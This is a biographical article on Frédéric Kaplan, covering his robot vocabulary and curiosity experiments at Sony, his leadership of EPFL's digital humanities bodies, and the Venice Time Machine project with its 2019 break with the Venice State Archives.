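# Frédéric Kaplan: from robot language at Sony to digital humanities at EPFL

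## Training, posts and books

Frédéric Kaplan is a French engineer and artificial intelligence researcher who holds the chair of Digital Humanities at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL). Digital humanities covers both the use of computational methods to study subjects such as history, art and literature, and the study of digital culture. Kaplan came to it from robotics, where his early experiments dealt with robots that form a vocabulary and choose what to learn. He later directed the Venice Time Machine, which EPFL and Ca' Foscari University began in 2012 to turn Venice's archives into a searchable model of the city over 1,000 years. He also developed a theory of "linguistic capitalism", his name for an economy in which companies profit from words, and extended it to generative AI in *Dealers de mots* (2026).

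On his staff page, EPFL credits Frédéric Kaplan with a dozen books, translated into several languages, and more than a hundred scientific publications. It also lists exhibitions of his work at the Venice Architecture Biennale, the Grand Palais and the Centre Pompidou in Paris, and the Museum of Modern Art in New York.

### From Paris to Lausanne

Kaplan earned his engineering degree at the École Nationale Supérieure des Télécommunications in Paris, a selective state school now called Télécom Paris, and his doctorate in artificial intelligence at the University of Paris VI, now part of Sorbonne University. According to *Frédéric Kaplan*, a short biography on the website of Europeana, the European digital heritage platform, he spent ten years as a researcher at Sony Computer Science Laboratory, the company's basic research arm, and then six at EPFL's pedagogical research laboratory. He became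 a professor in 2012, so he must have moved to EPFL in Lausanne around 2006 and started at Sony around 1996. Both durations are round numbers, so either date could be off by a year or so.

When Kaplan moved from Sony to a pedagogical laboratory, his subject changed from machine learners to human learners and the technology around them. He kept his old interests, and EPFL still lists intrinsic motivation and developmental systems, both topics from robotics, among his areas of expertise, along with innovative interfaces and gesture interaction. He also co-directed three EPFL doctorates that finished during these years or just after: Khaled Bachour's in 2010, Quentin Bonnard's in 2012 and Andrea Mazzei's in 2013.

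Kaplan also founded the company OZWE and served as its president. It became a studio for immersive games, which surround the player with a virtual world. Europeana ranks it among the world's leading studios of that type, but it does so in a biographical note, which is weak evidence for a ranking.

### The chair and the laboratory

In 2012, Kaplan became a professor at EPFL and founded the Digital Humanities Laboratory (DHLAB). According to EPFL's *Digital Humanities Laboratory*, the group develops computational ways of handling large collections of texts, images and complex documents, and digitizes artifacts, buildings and whole cities at high resolution. It also studies digital culture, including how software mediates language.

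In an interview for EPFL's *Courtesy Appointment for Frédéric Kaplan* (2013), Kaplan recalled that his laboratory grew out of an informal effort by a few researchers at EPFL and the neighbouring University of Lausanne. The effort then led to a sister laboratory at Lausanne. By 2013 the two institutions were preparing to host Digital Humanities 2014, which Kaplan described as the largest conference in the field.

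Kaplan, whose post was in the College of Humanities, was interviewed because the School of Computer and Communication Sciences had given him a courtesy appointment, which formally ties a professor to a second faculty. He was already in contact with several researchers there. He was discussing algorithms to analyse the building façades in old paintings and engravings with Pascal Fua, and was talking with Patrick Thiran and Matthias Grossglauser about the social networks of the past and the spread of epidemics such as the Black Death. Anastasia Ailamaki was advising on databases for very large quantities of historical traces, and Kaplan planned to explore specialised hardware for text mining with Babak Falsafi.

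Kaplan claimed that some of tomorrow's hard problems in information technology lie in the humanities, so he did not present these contacts as computer scientists merely helping historians. The problem he had in mind was uncertainty. A historical document may contain honest mistakes, lies, or an ideological slant that its writer took for fact. It may be damaged, and a modern reader who lacks the context may misread it. Scanning, transcription and indexing then add more errors. A database that stores only the final "fact" loses any trace of these uncertainties, so Kaplan wanted a formal record of how each piece of information was derived from its source.

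He called the proposed remedy a "fictional space", which would contain everything that someone could extract from a document or group of documents, with a degree of uncertainty attached to each item. Researchers would join these spaces into larger ones and look for contradictions, such as a person taking part in events after their death. They could also remove everything that depended on one author or one digitization technique and see what remained. The result would be several probable pasts, each tied to particular documents and working hypotheses, rather than a single reconstruction.

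Kaplan was describing plans rather than results, and he was speaking to his employer's news service, but his idea that the tools might also benefit computer science is substantive. He thought that methods for assembling data about the past could later improve the handling of data about the present, because the web techniques of the time lacked this flexibility. He also saw a conflict between the habits of computer scientists, who look for general models that fit many situations, and those of humanities scholars, who focus on specific cases. He expected the interesting projects to come from a balance between the two.

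### Running the humanities at EPFL

The Digital Humanities Institute, which groups the laboratory with other laboratories, dates from 2015. Its first director, Sabine Süsstrunk, left to lead the Swiss Science Council, and Kaplan succeeded her on 1 October 2020. The Institute then had five research groups, according to EPFL's *Frédéric Kaplan named director of Digital Humanities Institute* (2020): Kaplan's own and four others covering digital musicology, experimental museology, the history of science and technology, and social computing. It also ran a master's degree in digital humanities, one of few in the world at the time.

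The Institute was part of the College of Humanities, which was young and fairly small. Béla Kapossy, a historian from the University of Lausanne, had directed the College since 2018. EPFL's *CDH bids farewell to Director Béla Kapossy* (2022) credits him with developing a Global Issues programme that every first-year student took, and with new research groups in the history of science, ethics and game studies. Kaplan succeeded him on 1 August 2022 for a two-year term. EPFL (2023) later told staff in a newsletter that the school's management had extended the term to four years, until 31 July 2026.

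The same newsletter announced the linguist Rudolf Mahrer as the new head of the College's teaching programme in the humanities and social sciences. In his research, Mahrer treats the material and technological conditions of language as an underestimated cause of changes in how people use it, a theme close to Kaplan's writing on words and machines. In October 2023 the College also gained its first council, through which students and staff take part in decisions, as every other EPFL faculty already had.

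### The case for humanities among engineers

When he took up the directorship, Kaplan explained in EPFL's *Five questions for new CDH director Frédéric Kaplan* why an engineering school should teach and fund the humanities. He argued that scientific objects behave differently once they leave the laboratory, and that innovations do not always reach the people they were meant for. Culture, politics, economics and the surrounding technology all shape what becomes of an invention. Engineers who want their inventions to have an effect therefore need knowledge of these things, which the humanities and social sciences provide.

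Kaplan traced the split between the sciences and the humanities to the 19th and 20th centuries, when the fast-growing American university system put much of its money into science and technology. His example was C. P. Snow's 1959 Cambridge lecture on the "Two Cultures", which he summarised as a call to train more engineers and fewer historians, philosophers and literary critics for the sake of peace and prosperity. Kaplan thought this left humanities scholars so deeply frustrated that some began to claim their work had no practical use. He called the Two Cultures a "political myth" and wanted EPFL to break it.

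Kaplan's reading of Snow is harsh. Snow was a scientist who became a novelist, and his best-known complaint was that scientists and literary intellectuals had stopped understanding each other, which he considered a loss to both. He did want many more scientists and engineers, largely to help poor countries industrialise, but shrinking the humanities was not the main point of the lecture. Kaplan's argument depends only on the claim that the divide came from decisions about money and institutions rather than from the nature of the subjects, because other decisions can then undo it. He offered no figures for the funding history, so this part remains a sketch.

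A more serious worry is about the purpose this account gives the humanities. Kaplan wanted to turn their knowledge into "something directly usable" and spoke repeatedly of giving EPFL's innovations an effective impact. A historian or philosopher might reply that part of their job is to ask whether an innovation should have an impact at all. The interview doesn't rule this out, but gives it little room. Kaplan's 2013 position was more generous in one respect, since it had the humanities setting problems that computer scientists could not yet solve. The later interview does give the humanities another public role, through large open databases that let people outside the university build representations of the past around present concerns.

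Design was central to the plan. Kaplan wanted to use designers' methods in both research and training, partly because design deals with how physical and digital experiences fit together and when an object is better thought of as a service. He wanted to train engineers with "hybrid profiles" in technology and the humanities, arguing that people whose ideas changed the world often had such a mixture in their biographies. This is weak evidence, because nobody has counted the people with similar backgrounds who had no such influence, but the case for broader training does not depend on producing geniuses.

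### The end of the College

Kaplan's mandate as director ended while EPFL was winding down the College. On 1 January 2026, EPFL began a reorganization that moved the College's activities in stages to the School of Computer and Communication Sciences, the School of Architecture, Civil and Environmental Engineering, and two EPFL vice presidencies. The College has since closed, and Kaplan appears to have been its last director.

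EPFL's records conflict on when Kaplan stopped directing the College. EPFL's *Kaplan, Frédéric*, in the school's publications database, gives 12 February 2025 as the end of his directorship. But EPFL's *Organisation Chart 2025* (2025), in a version dated 1 December 2025, lists him as head of the College, and his staff page, EPFL's *Frédéric Kaplan*, still described him as its director in a copy stored in May 2026. That line was gone by August 2026. The database date looks like an administrative entry, and a departure during 2026 fits the other evidence much better.

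The Digital Humanities Institute survived the closure, as did the laboratory and the master's and doctoral programmes. Kaplan probably still directs the Institute. In November 2025 EPFL listed him as its director with no end date, and in August 2026 his staff page still listed him in the same administrative unit, under the School of Computer and Communication Sciences. Süsstrunk, his predecessor at the Institute, headed that school at the end of 2025. EPFL now marks the College's ethics group and game studies laboratory as archived projects, although they may have finished before the reorganization.

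As of August 2026, Kaplan's stated positions were the chair of Digital Humanities and the presidency of the Time Machine Organization, a non-profit association of more than 600 institutions. His courses come close to the training he argued for in 2022. According to EPFL, each session of one course covers the future of a single discipline, such as history, philosophy or art history, in an age of AI and big data. Students then build a digital prototype to speed up research or teaching in the humanities, using "vibe coding", which means describing the program they want in ordinary language and letting an AI model write it. In another course, students model the EPFL campus as an urban digital twin, a computer model of a place that combines live and historical data with predictions.

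## Robots that form a vocabulary and choose what to learn

For his doctorate, Kaplan studied how a population of machines can come to share a vocabulary when nobody assigns the words. He did the work at Sony's Paris laboratory between 1997 and 2000. His supervisors were Alexis Drogoul, who worked on systems of many interacting programs, and Luc Steels, who had built an early computer model of vocabulary formation in 1995. In *L'émergence d'un lexique dans une population d'agents autonomes*, Kaplan (2000) argued that engineers who tried to make machines talk had neglected the collective side of language. They built ever more complex machines to learn from a human teacher, whereas people can create a language among themselves. A year later he published a book on this research, *La naissance d'une langue chez les robots* ("The birth of a language among robots").

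His main example was the deaf children of Nicaragua, who had lived apart from one another until the first schools for them opened after 1979. Teaching methods such as lip-reading failed, but in playgrounds and on school buses the children pooled the gestures they used at home and created a sign language. Kaplan wanted machines to do something comparable, though only with words and their meanings, not grammar.

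In Kaplan's experiments, no software agent could survey the vocabulary of the whole population, and none could read or change another's internal data. The second restriction recreates a puzzle from the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which an explorer hears a local person say "gavagai" and point as a white rabbit runs past. The word might mean rabbit, animal, running or something else in the clearing, and the explorer can only narrow it down by hearing and using it on many occasions. Machines could avoid the puzzle by exchanging files, but Kaplan ruled this out because he wanted a method that would also work for machines with different bodies and knowledge.

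### One language game, step by step

The agents learned through language games. In these repeated, scripted exchanges, two agents try to communicate about something and adjust their words after success or failure. The idea goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein, and Steels had turned it into a computer model. Kaplan used a version called the guessing game. Suppose two agents face a red square, a blue triangle and a green circle.

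1. The speaker picks an object, say the red square, and looks for a category that separates it from the others, such as "red".
2. It utters the word that has the highest score for that category in its own memory. If it has no word, it makes one up.
3. The hearer looks up the meaning that has the highest score for that word, finds the object that fits, and points to it.
4. The speaker checks whether the hearer pointed to the right object.
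5. If not, or if the hearer did not know the word, the speaker points to the red square. The hearer then guesses what the word could have meant.

Afterwards the scores change by a fixed step, δ. The score s(m, w) is the strength of the link between meaning m and word w in an agent's memory. After a success, s(m, w) rises by δ, and the scores linking m to every other word and w to every other meaning fall by δ. After a failure, the score of the link the hearer used falls by δ, and that of the link the speaker intended rises by δ. In Kaplan's basic model, δ was 1, the scores had no upper or lower limit, and only the hearer adjusted them.

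Suppose an agent has two words for one object, each with a score of 0.5, and scores change in steps of 0.1. One success with the first word raises its score to 0.6 and lowers the other's to 0.4. The agent always speaks the word with the higher score, so from now on it will use the first word, and its listeners' scores will shift toward that word too.

### Why one word wins

A small lead therefore tends to grow. If slightly more agents prefer one word, hearers meet it slightly more often, and some of them switch to it. Kaplan gave a rough argument for how fast this happens. In the first N games among N agents, the choice of word drifts at random, which typically leaves one word ahead by a proportion of about 1/√N. Each further round of N games then roughly squares the ratio between the two groups. With 100 agents, a ratio of 1.1 to 1 becomes 1.21, then 1.46, 2.1, 4.6 and 21, so after five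 more rounds nearly all the agents prefer the same word. By this estimate, the number of games needed grows in proportion to N log N, and his simulations showed the same growth.

Agreeing on words for several meanings is harder than agreeing on a word for one, because the same word may be winning for two meanings at once. Kaplan tested different rules on populations of five agents and counted a run as a failure if the agents did not reach perfect communication within 50,000 games. When hearers copied speakers, 93 of 100 runs failed with two meanings and two words, and every run failed with three. Copying spreads a habit whether or not it helps agents communicate. When hearers adjusted their scores according to success, all 1,000 runs with two meanings converged, in about 75 games on average, but failures appeared as the number of meanings grew.

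Kaplan then tried three additions. Lowering the scores of rival links made agreement faster, though 6% of runs still failed with ten meanings. Letting the agents use many more words than there were meanings removed the failures. Showing the hearer the right answer after a mistake sped up agreement the most, but it brought back some copying, and with it many failures. Combining all three made agreement fast and reliable, which is why the full rule is more complicated than the basic idea seems to require.

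In one run, five agents with 20 meanings understood each other without error after about 1,000 games, even though they still used 25 words. Some agents preferred different words for the same thing, but everyone understood both. The vocabulary could also survive when Kaplan replaced the agents one by one with newcomers who knew nothing, because the newcomers learned the existing words. Above a certain rate of replacement, however, the shared vocabulary collapsed, and the success rate no longer rose above 20%.

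### The Talking Heads

The Talking Heads experiment moved the game from simulation to real cameras. At each site, two steerable cameras faced a white board with coloured geometric shapes on it. Software divided each image into objects and measured properties such as position, size and colour. The agents began with no categories and built them by splitting a scale in two, then splitting the halves again where a finer distinction was useful. For example, "red" might be the upper half of the redness scale. The agents pointed at an object by turning a camera towards it.

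Each agent was a piece of software that could travel over the internet to another site, borrow a camera there as its body, and play with whichever agents were present. Members of the public created the agents through a website, chose their routes and could suggest words to them. The experiment opened on 24 June 1999 in Paris, Brussels and Antwerp. Tokyo and a portable set-up joined later, and Lausanne took part for one week, when EPFL hosted a conference on artificial life.

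In the first 300,000 games, Kaplan counted more than 500 registered users, about 1,000 agents, 10,000 words and 300 categories. Success rates varied between 50% and 80%, which he attributed to new agents arriving and the scenes changing. *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*, by Steels, Kaplan and colleagues, gives totals of 400,000 games, just under 2,000 agents, 8,000 words and 500 concepts for the whole four months. The two word counts cannot both be right, since the longer period has the smaller number. Both accounts describe a core of about 100 words in regular use, eight of which accounted for most of the use.

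| Word | Main meaning | Share of use in the last 10,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| sesubipu | right | 21% |
| wogglesplat | left | 17% |
| rouge | red | 11% |
| kazozo | green | 9% |
| wegirira | blue | 9% |
| empty | bright | 8% |
| down | low | 6% |
| gorewa | high | 3% |

Kaplan had expected simple meanings like these to prevail. A newcomer can form them easily, and they work in many scenes and from different angles. Words for shape hardly spread, probably because many of the figures on the boards were alike in shape and size. A richer vocabulary would have required more varied scenes.

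No one had much control over what a word came to mean, as the history of "empty" shows. Early in the experiment, the lamps caused reflections on the boards, and the agents treated these as objects. One user saw an agent trying to name a patch where there was nothing and taught it the word "empty". The agent linked the word to brightness, which distinguished the reflection. The word then spread through the population and became the usual name for yellow objects, which were also bright. Users could never see which category an agent had linked to a word, so "triangle" could just as easily have come to mean "top left".

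Two agents could also succeed in the game without meaning the same thing by a word. "Bozopite" meant "large in area" to some agents and "wide" to others, and both meanings survived for a long time because large objects are usually wide. Only a tall, narrow object would expose the difference. "Down" had a general and a more specific meaning, but this rarely led to confusion because an object at the very bottom of a scene is often the only one in its lower half.

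A second run began in January 2000 with a new population and sites that included museums in Cambridge and Paris. It nearly failed because users launched hundreds of agents in the first weeks, and the newcomers did not play together often enough to settle on common words. A shared vocabulary formed only after the team limited how many agents could wait at each site and how many one user could control. The need for these limits complicates a claim of self-organization, but it fits Kaplan's earlier finding that too many newcomers prevent agreement.

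### What the designers built in

Steels and colleagues acknowledged how much they had supplied. They programmed the script of the game and the agents' willingness to cooperate and ability to point. They gave all agents the same kind of vision and the same way of dividing up a scale, and made them prefer the differences that stood out most in a scene, so that a hearer had a fair chance of guessing the speaker's meaning. Agents also received each other's words as text, without error. The designers left open which distinctions the agents would draw, which of these would get names, and what the names would be.

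Some of the names also came from people, who had taught the agents "rouge", "down", "wogglesplat" and "empty". These four words account for 42% of use in the table, half of what the core words cover together. Still, teaching a word to one agent did not make the others adopt it. One British user tried to organise a campaign to establish "apple" for round green objects, but the word is not among the eight that came to dominate.

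Agents needed pointing to form a vocabulary, but the evidence is mixed on whether they still needed it afterwards. In a simulation with 20 agents and 10 meanings, Steels and colleagues found that no vocabulary formed when pointing was very unreliable. One formed when pointing improved, and it survived when they made pointing unreliable again. But in the physical experiment, badly calibrated cameras destroyed an existing vocabulary, probably because new agents kept joining the population, and they had no words yet and could learn only from pointing.

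Steels and colleagues also said they believed that the same factors must have been present at the origin of human language. The experiments show only that these factors are enough to produce a small vocabulary, and human ancestors may have had others. The experiments also don't explain how the guessing game itself could have arisen. The game is already a convention, with turns, roles and an agreed way to signal failure, and Steels and colleagues called the origin of such shared scripts an open problem. The work is much better at explaining how a word spreads through a group that already wants to communicate.

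Kaplan thought that natural variation in light and camera viewpoint had helped to select robust words, as he had predicted, but he could not say whether well-designed artificial noise in a simulation would have done the same.

### Teaching words to a robot dog

In another line of work, a person replaced one of the machines. Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, his colleague at the Sony laboratory, recalled in *Comment les robots construisent leur monde* what they were asking in 1999, before a long series of experiments. They wanted to know whether a robot could learn the names of the things around it simply by seeing enough examples of images paired with sounds, such as the round shape of a ball with the word "ball".

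In *AIBO's first words*, Kaplan and Steels (2000) studied word learning with AIBO, Sony's robot dog. A person showed the robot one of three objects, such as a red ball, and told it the object's name. The person could then ask the robot what it was seeing and confirm or correct its answer. The robot stored views of the object with the word and compared new views with the stored ones.

Kaplan and Steels compared this kind of teaching with unguided learning. When a program sorted the robot's images by visual similarity alone, the groups did not correspond to the objects. A ball in shadow and a ball in sunlight can look less alike to a camera than two different toys under the same lamp. A shared word helps the robot group the two views of the ball, so Kaplan and Steels argued that language helps to form categories as well as label existing ones. The experiment was a very small test of this broad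 idea, since it used only three objects and relied heavily on a person to hold the right one in front of the camera at the right moment.

### Curiosity as a rule for choosing

In all these experiments, people decided what the machines would learn. The designers wrote the guessing game, and the teacher picked up the ball. In *Un robot curieux*, Kaplan and Oudeyer (2006) noted that some robots could by then recognise several thousand words but could not understand them or learn new ones. They proposed giving a robot its own motivation, curiosity, so that it would explore its surroundings without instructions.

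In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007), Oudeyer, Kaplan and Verena Hafner defined curiosity in a way that a machine can calculate. They rewarded the robot for learning progress, the rate at which its prediction errors fall. Rewarding large errors would leave the robot stuck in front of pure noise, such as the static on an untuned television, which it can never learn to predict, while rewarding small errors would leave it sitting still and staring at a wall.

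Their robot predicts what its sensors will register after each action and then measures how wrong it was. It keeps its experiences in a memory that starts as a single region. When a region holds too many examples, the program splits it in two, so that situations with similar outcomes end up together. Each region has its own predictor and its own record of errors. If E(t) is the average of the most recent errors in a region at time t, and τ is a fixed interval, then

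learning progress = E(t − τ) − E(t).

Suppose average errors go from 0.50 to 0.30 in one region, stay at 0.60 in a second, noisy region, and go from 0.05 to 0.04 in a third. Progress is 0.20, 0 and 0.01, so the robot chooses an action from the first region. The noisy region has the largest errors but shows no progress. Once the robot has mastered the first region, progress there also drops towards zero, and another region becomes more attractive. The robot sometimes acts at random, because otherwise it could never find out that a neglected region had become learnable.

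Kaplan and his co-authors tested this in the Playground Experiment. They put an AIBO on a baby's play mat with toys, including one it could bite and another it could hit to make it swing. The robot could turn its head, bite and strike, and it could sense whether an object was in view, in its mouth or swinging. It did not know which action suited which toy.

The robot's movements were disorganised at first. It then went through phases in which it concentrated on one type of action, such as looking around or biting, often without aiming at anything suitable. Later it aimed its bites at the toy it could bite and its blows at the toy that swung. Nobody had programmed this sequence, and its details varied between runs. But the researchers had given the robot ready-made movements and sensors that detected exactly the kinds of event that mattered on the mat. With raw camera images and control over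 every joint, the robot would have had far more possible regions and needed many more trials to measure progress in each.

Oudeyer later applied the idea to agents built on language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), Loris Gaven, Thomas Carta and colleagues, including Oudeyer but not Kaplan, gave such an agent a very large set of goals, each described in words. The agent estimates its learning progress on each goal and uses the estimates to decide what to practise. It can use similarities between descriptions to estimate its progress on goals it has not yet attempted, whereas the robot on the play mat had to try things in a region before it could measure progress there.

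## The Venice Time Machine and its successors

In 2012, Kaplan began work on the Venice Time Machine, a project to model Venice as it had been in earlier centuries. The Venice State Archives became the project's main source of documents. In *The Venice Time Machine*, Kaplan (2015) described plans for a large open-access database for research and teaching alongside the model. The Lombard Odier Foundation, the charity of a Geneva bank, helped fund the project.

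In *Représenter l'information historique*, an early set of slides about the project, Kaplan gave his team ten years to turn the State Archives' 80 km of documents into one giant information system. Machines would scan 450 volumes a day, and software would extract ten billion relations between people, places and other things. Users could then ask who lived in a certain palazzo in 1325, or what sea bream cost at the Rialto in 1433. Kaplan worked closely with Isabella di Lenardo, a historian of art and architecture. *Venice Time Machine* (di Lenardo and Kaplan, 2015) describes their goal as a kind of "Google map" of the past, with a hypothetical reconstruction of Venice for any year since its origins.

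Kaplan thought the work was urgent because people increasingly look only at what is online. In *Après Venise, des villes européennes désirent leur Time Machine* (Brouet and Evangelista, 2018), an article in EPFL's magazine, he said that everything from before 2000 "does not exist" because people cannot reach it digitally. This is an exaggeration, but few people can visit an archive and read its old handwriting.

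### Big Data of the Past

Kaplan called what he hoped to recover "Big Data of the Past". In *Big data of the past*, Kaplan and di Lenardo (2017) used the term for the large, systematic sets of records that earlier societies produced, which researchers must translate into present-day formats before computers can search and combine them. They described data as big relative to its time, in that it strains the usual methods of handling it, keeps growing, connects with other data, and can make new kinds of knowledge possible.

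These features reinforce one another. A government under pressure, perhaps because it has to run a larger territory, sets rules for recording people and goods. The rules make it easy to produce more similar records, and officials find new uses for the records, which creates demand for still more. Kaplan and di Lenardo called this loop a "data acceleration regime". One of their examples is Ebla, in present-day Syria, where archaeologists found 17,000 clay tablets and fragments from an administrative archive more than 4,000 years old.

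Records of this kind are useful because they follow rules. A tax register has fixed columns, so software can process thousands of entries the same way, which it cannot do with a play or a sculpture. People were extracting data from old records before computers existed. In the 19th century, Matthew Maury designed a standard form for ships' observations, transferred data from old logbooks to it, and published a work with about 1.2 million data points.

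Kaplan and di Lenardo acknowledged that such a translation can distort the evidence, because researchers choose some sources and neglect others, and may bend old categories to fit new ones. They also asked whether historians might one day reconstruct past social networks as densely as present ones. This seems unlikely for most people in the past, because states mainly recorded what they wanted to tax or control, and someone who owned nothing and stayed out of court may hardly appear in the records.

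### One property record, step by step

Venice's land register of 1808 is a good test because it is unusually orderly for an old record. Napoleon's administration ordered the survey to tax rents and sell state property. *Une approche computationnelle du cadastre napoléonien de Venise* (di Lenardo, Barman and colleagues, 2021) treats the survey as an early information system with three parts: a map with numbered parcels, a register describing each parcel, and an index of owners. The parcel number links the map to the register, much like a key in a modern database.

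An invented entry for a shop belonging to Luigi Morosini, son of the late Andrea, illustrates the process. An operator first scans the page. The project built a semi-automatic scanner for large and fragile documents, while a robotic one turned the pages of books and newspapers by itself.

Software then reads the handwriting. Historians and archivists transcribed more than 160,000 names, places and keywords by hand to train it. By 2018, according to Brouet and Evangelista, it got 4% of characters wrong in words it had not been trained on. If such errors are independent, a ten-letter name has about a one in three chance of containing at least one. Sofia Ares Oliveira, who worked on the system, compared them to typing mistakes in a search engine, which usually finds the right page anyway. This accuracy is good enough for finding a document but not for settling who owned a house. Di Lenardo,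 Viaccoz and colleagues therefore had people check all the transcriptions of the 1808 register (*The 1808 Napoleonic Land Registers of Venice*, 2025).

A different program reads the parcel numbers on the map. In slides on this step, di Lenardo, Kaplan and colleagues reported that 78% of its character errors were omissions, 19% substitutions and 3% additions. A missing digit could turn parcel 1284 into parcel 128 and assign Morosini a building in another part of the city. *A deep learning approach to Cadastral Computing* (Ares Oliveira, di Lenardo and colleagues, 2019) presented a fully automatic pipeline for such registers, but people checked both the text and the maps by hand for the published Venice data.

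The next task is to extract the owner's name. Clerks often wrote "suddetto" ("the aforesaid") instead of repeating it, and "q." for "son of the late". The 2025 dataset keeps this wording and adds a standardised version of the surname, first name and family ties.

If a Luigi Morosini also owns a house across the canal, the program treats him as the same man only if the two records have an identical first name and surname and share at least one other trait, such as the father's name or a relative who is a co-owner. This rule produced 9,312 merges and left 12,277 distinct owners. Matching on names alone would have produced 14,684 merges and, by subtraction, only about 6,900 owners. The count of property owners in Venice thus depends heavily on a rule chosen in the 2020s. Di Lenardo and her co-authors took the cautious option and published a log of every merge with its reasons. Their paper gives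 the number of shared traits for only 5,857 merges, so judging the other 3,455 requires the log.

Finally, the parcel number links the shop to its location on a modern map. The researchers aligned the 27 sheets of the old map using landmarks that have not changed since 1808. Bridges, canals and riverbanks are less accurate, and some parcels shifted slightly when the team corrected the joins between sheets. The 1808 date is also approximate, because officials compiled the survey between 1807 and 1811.

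The 2021 article also describes a list of rules for checking the information. An entry that breaks a rule may contain an error made by either the software or a surveyor in 1808, so the rules help to assess both.

### Keeping facts and inferences apart

An older tax register, from 1740, has no map. Researchers placed its properties by matching place names, retracing the officials' door-to-door route, and looking for features that reappear in 1808, so the positions are inferred. The rents are recorded in the register, but owners declared them themselves and had a reason to understate them.

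Kaplan planned to record how each piece of information was derived, but databases for linked information usually store statements in three parts, such as "the rebuilding of the Rialto Bridge", "took place in" and "1588–1591", which leaves no obvious room for the source or the degree of certainty. In *Encoding metaknowledge for historical databases* (2014), Nuessli and Kaplan proposed giving each statement its own identity, so that researchers could attach further information to it. In Kaplan's slides, the statement about the bridge has a reliability of 0.8 and lists Kaplan as its author. Another entry, with a reliability of 0.9, records that an algorithm took the word "Rialto" to mean the bridge after a comparison with Wikipedia.

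A figure like 0.8 is no more reliable than the judgement behind it, and it may look more exact than it is. The record of who or what made each inference is probably more valuable, because it lets researchers discard the output of a faulty program.

Such records also make Kaplan's "fictional spaces" workable, the separate pasts he had described in 2013. If one document puts the painter Albrecht Dürer in Venice in early June 1502 and another implies that he was in Nuremberg, the system would keep two spaces, because he could not have been in both places. But if every contradiction forced a split, historians would end up with many tiny pasts. Kaplan and di Lenardo therefore suggested letting researchers bend each rule a little, with a penalty for doing so. Writing the rules requires historical knowledge, since whether someone could appear in two cities within a week depends on how fast people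 travelled.

### Promises and results

By February 2018, two years after scanning began, the project had digitized 190,000 documents from the State Archives, 720,000 photographic documents from the Cini Foundation's art collection, and 3,000 volumes on the history of Venice. Kaplan told EPFL's magazine that this was less than 1% of what existed.

| Measure | Early aim | Later result |
|---|---|---|
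| Coverage | 80 km of archives in ten years | less than 1% of existing material by February 2018 |
| Volume of data | 100 terabytes | about 8 terabytes from the State Archives by September 2019 |
| Extracted information | 10 billion relations | more than 34,000 data points in the 1740 and 1808 registers |

The last row compares different units and leaves out the project's other databases, but these differences are far too small to explain the gap. Totals also vary with what people count. The magazine article also mentions more than two million scanned documents, and *Can Venice be saved?*, a text in EPFL's repository, refers to "millions of pages and photographs".

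The project produced working tools. One let users search the scanned archives by keyword and correct misread words. Another, Replica, found similar poses and motifs in photographs of artworks, and a third traced citations in the scholarly literature on Venice. Di Lenardo also reported historical findings, including evidence from notarial records that commoners bought a great deal of property from the middle of the 18th century, which she said studies focused on the nobility had missed. A large set of ordinary records ought to yield this kind of result, but the source for it is a staff magazine, not a published analysis.

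### The break with the State Archives

On 19 September 2019, the State Archives announced they were suspending the collaboration. EPFL said it was surprised. According to Swissinfo, the Archives had emailed the press release to Venetian institutions but not to EPFL, whose management received a separate letter.

SlashGear's *Venice Time Machine Project Temporarily Sunk*, which draws on interviews in the journal *Nature*, describes the partners' agreement as a non-binding memorandum of understanding from 2014. Gianni Penzo Doria, the Archives' director in 2019, said the digital files were practically useless because the team had not documented its process properly. He wanted the team to follow the guidelines of InterPARES, an international project on the authenticity of digital records. Kaplan called the dispute "essentially a misunderstanding" and said his team had followed ISAD(G), the International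 Council on Archives' standard for describing archival material.

Both men could have been right. A description can help people find and understand a document without proving that a digital copy is faithful or will remain so. The complaint was still awkward for Kaplan, who had argued for years that historical databases should document every step. It was also awkward for the Archives, whose director in 2014, Raffaele Santoro, said he had not known which method the project used but had assumed it was valid, partly because his own staff were closely involved.

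The partners also disagreed about access. In the Time Machine Organization's *Official statement* (2019), Kaplan's side maintained that free, open access had been the basis of the partnership from the start, and that the Archives had received all the scans for long-term conservation. According to Swiss press reports collected in Kaufmann's *Rififi dans les humanités numériques* (2020), the Archives rejected open publication on the web and wanted specific agreements on which data to release and how. Penzo Doria also said there was no long-term plan for preserving the images. Giving the Archives the scans does not answer that objection, because someone must maintain the files for decades.

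A disagreement over money worsened the dispute. Penzo Doria complained that "not a single euro" of the project's Swiss and European funding had gone to the Archives. Kaplan had pointed to indirect support in the form of scanners, servers and digital copies, but Penzo Doria replied that the equipment served the work in Lausanne.

The Archives ended the collaboration for good on 27 December 2019. EPFL said it would continue with other partners, such as Ca' Foscari, but Kaplan and di Lenardo dated the project from 2012 to 2019 in *Building a Mirror World for Venice* (2020). Research on material already collected continued with a Swiss grant. The 1808 data appeared in August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, so one important register now has the open access Kaplan wanted, but the archive as a whole does not.

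### From one city to Europe

In a 2016 manifesto, Kaplan imagined universities across Europe working together to share Europe's cultural heritage, and several national delegates to the European Commission took up the idea. The proposal entered the competition for a FET Flagship, a research programme worth up to one billion euros over ten years. In February 2018, 165 institutions from 32 countries applied with a plan to map 5,000 years of history.

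They won only a preparatory grant of about one million euros. The funded project ran from 1 March 2019 to 12 March 2020, according to Europeana's *Time Machine* (2020). The Commission meanwhile dropped its plans for new flagships, so none of the competitors received the billion euros.

The Time Machine Organization kept the network together. By September 2019 it had an address in Vienna, and that month it assured its partners that the dispute in Venice was a local matter. It connects local projects and encourages archives to attach a standard rights statement to each digital image, a practice that might have prevented some of the trouble in Venice. In 2026 its website advertised a conference in Mainz on 3D models of cultural heritage.

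Amsterdam, Nuremberg, Paris, Jerusalem, Budapest and Naples had started Time Machines without waiting for the European money. Amsterdam's city archives, for instance, were scanning 30,000 large volumes of notarial records. Di Lenardo's research suggests why linking cities' archives matters. She found Flemish records of taxed paintings bound for Italy but no trace of import duty on them in Venice, and concluded that smugglers had hidden them in crates of pork or carpets.

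### Reading maps by the thousand

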